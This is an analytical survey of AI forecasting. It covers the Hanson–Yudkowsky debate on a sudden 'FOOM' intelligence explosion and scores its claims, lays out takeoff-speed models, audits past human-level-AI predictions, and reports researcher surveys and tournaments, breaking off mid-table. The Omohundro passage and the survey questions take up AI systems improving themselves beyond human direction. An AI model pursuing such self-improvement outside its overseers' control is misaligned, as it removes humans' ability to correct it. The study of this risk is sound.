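Hanson started from three past events that had sharply raised the growth rate of the human economy: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He said growth became a hundred or more times faster each time. The gains also became more widely spread. Early humans displaced their closest relatives, who could not copy them. Farming spread about half through farmers taking new land and half through their neighbours copying or intermarrying with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early but did not take over the world. Hanson thought the gains spread more widely because knowledge leaked more easily, and he expected it to leak between AI projects too.

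Hanson inferred from the same history that the next transition would take a few years at most and leave an economy that doubled in between a week and a month. His view was gradual only in comparison with Yudkowsky's. He put the chance that the historical pattern would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half, which seems sensible for a pattern with so few cases.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how to forecast. Yudkowsky thought that a trend produced by human engineers was a poor guide to what would happen once much faster minds replaced them. Hanson replied that new theories are easy to invent, and that people should rely on concepts that have already worked on familiar problems. He relied mostly on the economics of growth.

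### How the checkable claims turned out

The most detailed attempt to score the debate is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, published in 2023. It compares how much the fifteen years after the debate would have surprised each man's followers, and puts Hanson slightly ahead.

Yudkowsky's clearest mistake so far was about who would build advanced AI. In 2011 he said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team with some new deep insights. But the systems that AI companies were giving research tasks by 2026 came from large firms with very expensive data centres. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) puts annual spending on AI research and development at $52 billion at the start of the decade and a projected $250 billion in 2025. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come largely from companies that track investment, but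 they are far beyond the budget of a small team.

Hanson also predicted more accurately where AI's abilities would come from. He expected them to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with new designs a minor addition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet transformed image recognition, largely because running it on graphics chips let its designers make it much bigger. For the rest of that decade, the computing power used to train leading models doubled about every six months. Training the language models that followed also required a large share of everything people had written.

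Yudkowsky's strongest counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Within days it had surpassed what people had worked out over centuries. Hanson thought this was very slight evidence, because his view had always allowed for narrow tools to progress quickly without human knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that AI needed human examples to get started on the more complicated games *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2*. This is wrong about *Dota 2*, which OpenAI's program learned from scratch by playing against itself, so the record on games is more favourable to Yudkowsky than the retrospective suggests. However, games provide a clear score and unlimited practice, which most research does not.

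Yudkowsky has since said that modern AI needs so much more computing power than a desktop computer has because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". He may be right that a better design could manage with far less, though nobody has tested that. Even if he is, his expectation about how AI would actually develop was still wrong.

Hanson predicted that AI designs would converge, as designs had in most earlier technologies, and that projects would then share ideas easily. The field did converge on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. Engineers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another, and can sometimes merge two versions of the same model by averaging their internal numbers. People do most of this work, while Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about AIs trading with each other. But Yudkowsky had also expected the designs to stay too different for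 such sharing.

By late 2026, several companies had models of similar ability, and none was far ahead. Hanson had doubted that the leading project could get much more than a year ahead, although he was writing about brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a scanned human brain on a computer. The close race is limited evidence against Yudkowsky, because he expected the winner to pull away only after its AI had begun to make large improvements to itself.

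Hanson's clearest misses were on brain emulation and Cyc. He guessed that emulation would arrive first, within about two to six decades. In 2026 nobody was close to emulating a human brain, while AI written by programmers had become part of ordinary office work. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers Hanson's position less relevant for this reason and says that the researcher Paul Christiano, who later argued and bet with Yudkowsky about gradual progress, has taken over the case for it. Hanson also thought that Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common sense by hand, was promising. Yudkowsky considered it almost worthless as a route to intelligence, and language models have since far surpassed it. Hanson was right that machines would need a great deal of human knowledge, but wrong about how to supply it.

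Progress up to 2026 was fast, but no system jumped from weakness to dominance. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is far short of FOOM. Yudkowsky had said in advance that he would count it "as a hit against me to some degree" if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI understanding its own design well enough to take over the work. That is a fair description of much of what happened.

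Yudkowsky deserves some credit for expecting AI systems to have broad abilities. He doubted that anyone could build an AI to replace a human in biology research without also building something that could learn many other jobs. The same language models now write code, summarise medical papers and draft contracts. He later went further, claiming that Hanson had thought a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should not exist, and that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear prediction in the debate that simple designs would generalise so widely.

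Much of the rest can't be scored. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson said how to count insights, so the transformer could be one of Yudkowsky's ten or one of Hanson's thousands of small improvements. They also didn't say how good AI would be at research when the fast phase began, or how large a lead would settle the question. Yudkowsky deliberately made only qualitative predictions because he thought small irregularities would make the path impossible to calculate, which left little to check about speed.

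Even the headline odds of a single AI taking off suddenly would be hard to test. Suppose Hanson's were exactly 1% and Yudkowsky's 10%. A sudden takeoff would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of ten. If none ever happens, that would favour Hanson by a factor of only 1.1, because he would have given that outcome a 99% chance and Yudkowsky 90%. Yudkowsky often sounded more confident than 10%, but even at 50%, the absence of a sudden takeoff would favour Hanson by a factor of only about two.

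### Disputes over the score

Of the five claims that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats as fairly easy to judge, it gives three to Hanson (sharing learned content between AIs, sharing improvements between projects, and the importance of computing power) and two to Yudkowsky (Cyc and AI before emulation). Hanson's lead depends on counting the two claims about sharing separately, though they are nearly the same prediction. Counting them once makes the score two each. I would still put Hanson ahead, because computing power and data had far more influence on the period than Cyc did, but that is a judgement about how much each claim should count.

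Others read the record differently. One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that it interprets Hanson's predictions in ways he would not have accepted. Another said that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out after its deadline, "it might have been astrology the whole time". Yudkowsky says he did better than Hanson.

Garfinkel criticized Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, but did not want to claim that Hanson had done well either. He mentioned Hanson's support for Cyc and his expectation that AI would need many separate modules, but preferred Hanson's general view of computing power and data.

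El Louadi rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote in November 2025 that no AI had ever kept improving itself without human direction, and that attempts had made small gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. This is useful evidence about the period before 2026, but his charts add less than they seem to. The "observed" line in one chart is calculated from the growth of computing power and a known scaling law, so it would look smooth however the models had performed. Another chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

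The more important defence of Yudkowsky is that the decisive phase has not yet begun. He had already written in December 2008 that he expected the real explosion once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, though the process might start earlier. On this view, the years of large data centres and close competition come before the event he was forecasting.

Even with this defence, his theory can be refuted, because he listed outcomes that "shouldn't happen". In one, an AI improves itself to the level of a very smart human and then stops. In another, programmers push an AI past the smartest humans and it keeps improving smoothly, without understanding itself well enough to set off an intelligence explosion. He also set an upper limit on the threshold, at an AI slightly beyond human ability that could write its own textbooks on AI theory. If such systems existed and progress stayed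 gradual for several years, he would be wrong. A few months of gradual progress would not refute him, since he said a FOOM lasting two years would still support his argument.

But the threshold is vague. After a few years of gradual progress, a defender could say that the AI still lacked real insight into its own design. And if events before the threshold can't count against the central claim, AlphaGo Zero can't support it either. The early evidence does bear on Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting one project to win, such as incompatible designs and modest hardware needs. Those reasons are weaker than they were in 2008, even if the conclusion is still untested.

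### Returns on thinking, and three speeds of takeoff

Yudkowsky tried to make the argument more exact in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much additional thinking ability an AI gets by investing its thinking in better algorithms, faster hardware or more hardware, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He discussed evidence from human evolution, chess programs and Moore's Law, and proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns so that people could see which curves were inconsistent with the historical record. He still expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware, but admitted that he could not rule out a large organisation building the first advanced AI with huge amounts of hardware.

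He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, as he had in 2008. Suppose each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.5, one initial improvement leads to a total of two, including the first, and if k is 0.9, to a total of ten. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, and raising it from 0.9994 to 1.0006 turns a dying reaction into a growing one.

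Growth can still be slow above that threshold. At k = 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 rounds to double. A reactor can complete those in a tenth of a second, but if each round were a three-month training run, doubling would take about 290 years. Doubling in two years with three-month rounds would require a k of about 1.09. A forecast of sudden takeoff therefore needs both an estimate of how long each round takes and evidence that returns are high enough.

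Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate its standard vocabulary by sorting takeoffs according to how long they last:

| Takeoff | Duration |
|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Slow | Decades or centuries |

Bostrom described a system's rate of improvement as optimisation power (the amount of well-directed effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly it resists improvement). If the AI supplies the effort in proportion to its own ability, and recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially, or faster still if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom thought a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive, but he did not claim to know when it would start.

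His categories show that little of the Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute was about speed alone. Yudkowsky's two-year FOOM is a moderate takeoff, and so, roughly, is Hanson's transition of a few years at most. They could have agreed on the duration and still disagreed about whether one project or the whole economy would take off. Forecasters therefore need to state both the duration and what would take off, because a label such as "slow" or "fast" gives only the duration.

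The main forecast became harder to test when it shifted from a date to the speed of takeoff. Vinge's forecast of "within thirty years" could be judged a failure once the thirty years were up, without assessing his reasoning. A forecast of a fast takeoff has no deadline, and if Yudkowsky is right, it may be too late to act on the result once anyone can check it.

The argument about the shape of a takeoff also produced claims about the years before it, and those were the claims people could later score. Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly made them in passing, without numbers, which is why their readers were still arguing about them fifteen years later. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing observable triggers for reassessment in advance, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Either trigger would give both sides something to commit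 to before a takeoff started, though neither would settle how fast it would be.

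## 2012–2022: audits of past predictions

A few famous forecasters are a poor guide to how well people in general predict AI. From 2012 onwards, several researchers collected many predictions and scored them by common rules. Most of the predictions concern human-level AI or technology in general. The researchers reached different conclusions, partly because they handled vague and half-right predictions differently.

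### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the database for the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

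Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with 50% probability, he took that year. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgement because they can mean either a range or a deadline. Vinge's 1993 prediction would become 2008 if read as a range and 2023 if read as a deadline.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The largest cluster fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed had a similar distribution. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failed ones.

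One popular explanation for the cluster is that a date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but is too distant for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another explanation, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate life expectancy fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

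Armstrong and Sotala had also expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. People who predict the date of human-level AI get almost no feedback. Many of them projected when computing power would match the brain's and assumed that AI would follow, without showing that it needed no new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala point out that steady engineering work is fairly predictable, but that nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis.

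The cluster is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. Suppose AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is then 20 years, even after a decade without AI, so a sensible forecaster could repeat "twenty years" indefinitely. But that forecaster should also give AI a 29% chance of arriving within ten years and a 25% chance of taking more than forty, a spread that a single date doesn't show.

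### Where the reanalysis disagreed

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and its entry for 62 predictions was "expert authority". This matched the number of supposed experts. The label seems to have meant either that an expert gave no reasons or that a non-expert relied on experts. AI researchers who did give an argument were therefore counted as non-experts, and Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

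Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive, had sorted the forecasters into four groups by occupation. Armstrong then compared how far in the future each group's predictions fell. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
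|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Of the groups, the people most committed to building human-level AI expected it soonest. These figures can't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived and the groups are small.

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also edited the data for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It cut the 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years. It also replaced Armstrong's midpoints with the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, the latest year for which it implied the opposite, or both. Taking the midpoint can make someone who expects AI "within about 100 years" seem fifty years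 more optimistic than someone who expects it "in about 100 years". The median was 2030 under Armstrong's method, while the two new medians were 2037 and 2033.

AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates, and the typical difference was around a decade. People with exciting views are more likely to publish them, so any collection of volunteered forecasts is probably biased toward early dates.

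Its other objection concerned the failed predictions. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the twelve predictions have failed: three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but a third of the total. Failed predictions should therefore be shorter on average than the full set, even if forecasters never change their habits. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that if failed predictions and the full set have matching distributions, recent forecasters must be behaving differently from earlier ones, which is the reverse of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. Neither inference is strong, because the data include only fifteen failures.

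A direct comparison gives Armstrong and Sotala some support. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between those writing before 2000 and those writing later, a gap that could easily be chance. But all six predictions from before 1980 had AI arriving sooner than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

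### Whether early optimism was typical

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. The proposal was for ten people to spend two months working on machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems reserved for humans, and "improve themselves". Armstrong and colleagues judged the plan careful, well informed and badly wrong. That verdict is a little harsh, because the proposal promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems.

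The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in computing, but his 1965 attack on AI research was much more accurate. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he identified ambiguity in language and the importance of context as serious obstacles. He went too far in concluding that digital computers could make no direct progress towards intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a reasonable person in 1965 would have trusted the computer scientists over Dreyfus. Relying on credentials would have been a mistake in this case, although two cases can't show that outsiders generally make better predictions.

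Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, also found Dreyfus's critique impressive. He places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973 and thinks that some, but not all, of the earliest AI researchers expected human-level machines within a couple of decades. Most early publications gave no forecast. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky failed to persuade John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

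Muehlhauser also found that later writers had exaggerated some of the early forecasters' optimism. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in work such as face-to-face service, so it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI.

The best evidence on ordinary researchers is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first group's forecast had failed by 1992 and the second group's by 2022. The survey suggests that most of the field was less optimistic than its famous researchers, but it came late in the period, after several disappointments,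 so we can't tell from it what the same people would have said in 1960.

Commercial excitement returned in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks it was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. The collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. He calculated that about 70% of its 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI created, and contractors working with MIRI assembled the original collection. The collection therefore contains fewer than 65 independent judgements, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from its patterns.

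### Scoring the futurists

Technology forecasters make many shorter-range claims, so auditors have more to score. Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers assessed in random order, giving the predictions until 2011 to come true. Of the 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and 11% reached no verdict. Armstrong and colleagues considered the combined 42% for "true" and "weakly true" impressive because many of the predictions were specific. That share rises to 48% if the assessments without a verdict are excluded. Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one review of his own and 127 of 147 in another.

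In 2022, Arb Research scored predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, for Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had asked whether anybody could predict that far ahead. He chose the three because they were famous for their fiction rather than for correct forecasts. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes the method.

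Arb took predictions only from the 475 files it collected, which covered about a third of the writers' non-fiction. Its scorers marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no existing trend behind it). If a prediction had no clear date, they usually gave it the average time span of that writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky counted only predictions for at least 30 years ahead, and left the ambiguous cases out of his percentages. The last two columns below show the results if those cases are counted as misses or as hits.

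| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Rate without ambiguous cases | Rate if they are misses | Rate if they are hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Karnofsky rated Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. Among difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky admitted there is no benchmark for a good score, so his overall verdict of "fine" rests on his judgement of how hard the predictions were. He had an interest in the answer, but he linked to the individual scores so that readers could disagree.

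Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict the same year. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were old and precise enough to check. The business futurist Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Kurzweil 7%, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3% in the part of his book that Luu read. Luu's 7% for Kurzweil is compatible with the volunteers' 42% because he scored a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, which an admirer had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy.

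Luu then added some people he remembered as good forecasters, which he admits could bias the comparison. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, who reported winning all 23 of his resolved public bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. Caplan is the clearest case in these audits of someone doing well by limiting his claims. Luu points out that this method can't predict a big change until it is already very likely, so a forecaster with a perfect record of this kind would give little warning of an intelligence explosion.

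### One prediction with two verdicts

In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. He added that, perhaps within fifty years, a person could conduct business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb marked this correct. Karnofsky agreed, assuming Clarke meant something like making a business call. If Clarke meant that a person would be no less productive working from Bali, the prediction was wrong, since being in the same city as colleagues and clients still had advantages in 2014.

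The scorer also has to choose a deadline. Karnofsky lists the prediction as being about 2000, but fifty years from 1964 is 2014, when far more people had smartphones and fast internet. Splitting the prediction into two claims would give one clear hit, for contacting friends, and one debatable result, for conducting business.

Arb's scorers later lowered the difficulty rating of Clarke's prediction to 3, which Karnofsky thought was too low. This removed it from the strictest category, difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, where Clarke has six hits and five misses. Restoring it would raise his hit rate from 55% to 58% if it counted as a hit, or lower it to 50% if it counted as a miss. Categories this small can't separate a good forecaster from a mediocre one, because a single prediction can change the rate by several points.

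Luu shows how the same choice affects a whole record. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for predictions from 2004 as written, but 7 or 8 out of 9 for getting the general direction right. Luu used the stricter standard for the futurists. He didn't score Kaku's statements that something "may" happen, which would be true whatever happened, and he found John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler mostly too vague to score. Leaving out vague predictions is fair, but it lets a forecaster avoid a bad score by being vague.

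Generous readers, by contrast, can count almost any prediction as correct. Some people credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he foresaw a system that would measure wealth in energy. But in the interview they rely on, Fuller argued that because energy cannot be destroyed, wealth could only increase, which does not describe Bitcoin.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree in large part because they chose different forecasters and asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can make non-obvious long-range predictions that are often right. Luu asked which methods people should trust, and he counted a false prediction against the method even when the general idea was good. Both can be right, because a forecaster who is correct 40% of the time on surprising claims is useful to someone preparing for several possible futures but dangerous to someone who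 acts on each claim as if it were certain.

### Long-range forecasts outside AI

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism, shows why hit rates and confidence need separate scores. According to Karnofsky, a 2002 paper judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser interpreted Kahn and Wiener as 90–95% confident in them. At those levels their average Brier score would be between 0.45 and 0.50, considerably worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Their forecasts could still have been informative if most people at the time would have given the predicted events a much lower chance.

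Two other papers on long-range forecasts found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%. Karnofsky had read only their abstracts and thought the figures meant little unless readers knew how hard the predictions were.

Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false. In a 2020 follow-up on his 1999 predictions for 2019, false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. This fits the idea that accuracy falls as predictions extend further into the future, although the predictions for 2019 may also have been more ambitious.

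Armstrong and Sotala draw on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 work on political forecasters to suggest that it is a good sign when an expert is less rigid about theory and stays closer to the evidence. Luu reached similar conclusions after scoring futurists. Those with poor records tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject and seldom examined their mistakes. Better forecasters knew their subject in detail and criticised their own errors, sometimes more harshly than Luu did.

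### How little of this concerns self-improvement

Very few of the audited predictions are about recursive self-improvement or takeoff speed, and the auditors do not score them separately. Among the early forecasts that Muehlhauser quotes, only Good's and the disputed Minsky quotation in *Life* extend to an intelligence explosion. Arb sorted the predictions it audited by whether they concerned technology itself or its economic or cultural effects.

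Armstrong and Sotala's method also removed most of what their data could have shown about takeoff. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence, Armstrong entered it as a date for human-level AI, reasoning that such cases were few and that about as many concerned less-than-human AI. He recorded one year per prediction, so someone who expected superintelligence two years after human-level AI could have the same entry as someone who expected it fifty years after. The 95 dates can therefore serve as a biased reference class for claims about when human-level AI will arrive, but they provide no base rate for how quickly it would then improve.

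One of the 2014 case studies examined Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI built for almost any goal, even playing chess, would try to improve itself. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that this could happen but thought he needed further assumptions to show that it very likely would. Omohundro gave no date or speed, so nobody can include his claim in a tally of forecasts.

They also tested Hanson's pattern of economic transitions by imagining slightly different histories, in which a different climate could have delayed farming or the ancient Greeks might have started a slower industrial revolution. If so, the timing of past transitions was partly accidental and is a weak basis for predicting the date or speed of the next one. This is a criticism of Hanson's reasoning, since the transition he predicted has not yet happened.

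Of the forecasts scored in these audits, the one closest to a takeoff forecast is about medicine. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years medical advances would push the gain above a full year, so that life expectancy would rise faster than people aged. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration. To meet the forecast, the annual gain in the United States would have had to grow fivefold within a decade, rather than double as Kurzweil's starting figure implied.

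## 2014–2026: surveys, forecasting panels and a public bet

Old predictions reveal little about takeoff because most forecasters predicted only the arrival date. In a survey, researchers can ask everyone the same question about what happens afterwards, and they have done this several times since 2012. Forecasting panels have also made many short-range predictions whose deadlines have now passed.

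### Questions about an intelligence explosion

In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people: participants at two conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. They received 170 replies and reported the results in 2014. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point and within thirty.

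The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The 29 respondents who were among the most-cited authors gave lower medians of 5% and 50%. Only the two-year answer bears much on self-improvement, because thirty years of ordinary human research could also produce such machines, and Müller and Bostrom did not ask who or what would do the work.

In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, and asked some of them about the feedback loop itself. The question presented an argument that starts from AI systems doing "nearly all research and development". Improvements in AI would then speed up technology, "including further progress in AI". In less than five years, the loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents rated how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct".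 *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives their answers:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half the respondents therefore put the chance at 40% or less. The wording makes the answers hard to interpret, because the argument claims only that the loop *could* have this effect. Someone who gave a tenfold acceleration a 15% chance might reasonably tick "quite likely" to mean that it could happen, or "quite unlikely" to mean that it probably won't.

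A separate question in the same survey avoided that ambiguity. Researchers estimated the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after HLMI. Their median estimates were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. So researchers mostly expected a large acceleration eventually but doubted that it would be abrupt.

These views changed little in the next two surveys. In 2022 the median respondent gave the explosion argument "about even" odds, and in 2023 slightly more than half of respondents again chose "about even" or higher. Nobody can score the answers yet, because the argument applies only once AI does nearly all research and development.

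### How the date for human-level machines moved

The expected arrival date changed much more. AI Impacts defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* attaches this condition to all the dates. AI Impacts turned each person's answers into a probability curve and combined the curves. The dates below are when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

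| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts did not publish the results of the December 2024 survey until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a 10% response rate. It also reports the researchers' warning that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts found its respondents.

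Over eight years, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by 27 years. The biggest drop came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that drop as 13 years, using a slightly different figure for 2022. AI Impacts recruited from more venues in 2023, so a different mix of respondents could explain a small part of the change.

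All three revisions moved the HLMI date earlier, which is at best weak evidence that researchers were slow to adjust. If forecasters are using their evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. But even if each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have moved the date earlier one time in eight.

The table's last column is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to quote a single date. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. Yet in the latest survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 56 years later than every task. That gap is almost three times the total shift in the HLMI date since 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, the two dates moved in opposite directions.

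Respondents who picture surgeons or judges may be thinking about law and custom, although AI Impacts told them to consider only what would be feasible. According to Portfolio, the researchers themselves find the size of the gap between the task and occupation answers unclear. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the answers and combined both sets into one estimate. He also showed the range covering the middle half of individual forecasts. A combined estimate stops people from quoting only the answer they prefer, but it averages two sets of beliefs that can't both be right.

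Smaller changes in how a question is framed also affect the answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance after a stated number of years. The second form tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that differences in framing can move the result by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

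Whether an event counts as having happened can also depend on how it is defined. In early October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement. It described this as a system helping to make a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with reduced human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 26% answered that this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 3% said it would never happen. Even if the sample was random, the 26% has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points. The question also left "reduced" undefined, so researchers looking at the same laboratory could answer differently depending on whether they count AI-written training code.

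### Panels whose forecasts have come due

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments that were mostly about geopolitics, and 80 specialists in AI and other risks. Participants gave forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and revised their numbers. Most of the questions were about catastrophes many decades away, but some concerned AI's performance by 2025.

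One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this by 2025, with a median date of 2035, and the domain experts gave 8.6%, with a median date of 2030. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records as meeting the gold-medal standard. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score.

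Participants had also predicted the best scores on three benchmarks by mid-2025, and the institute later calculated how much probability they had given to the results that occurred:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
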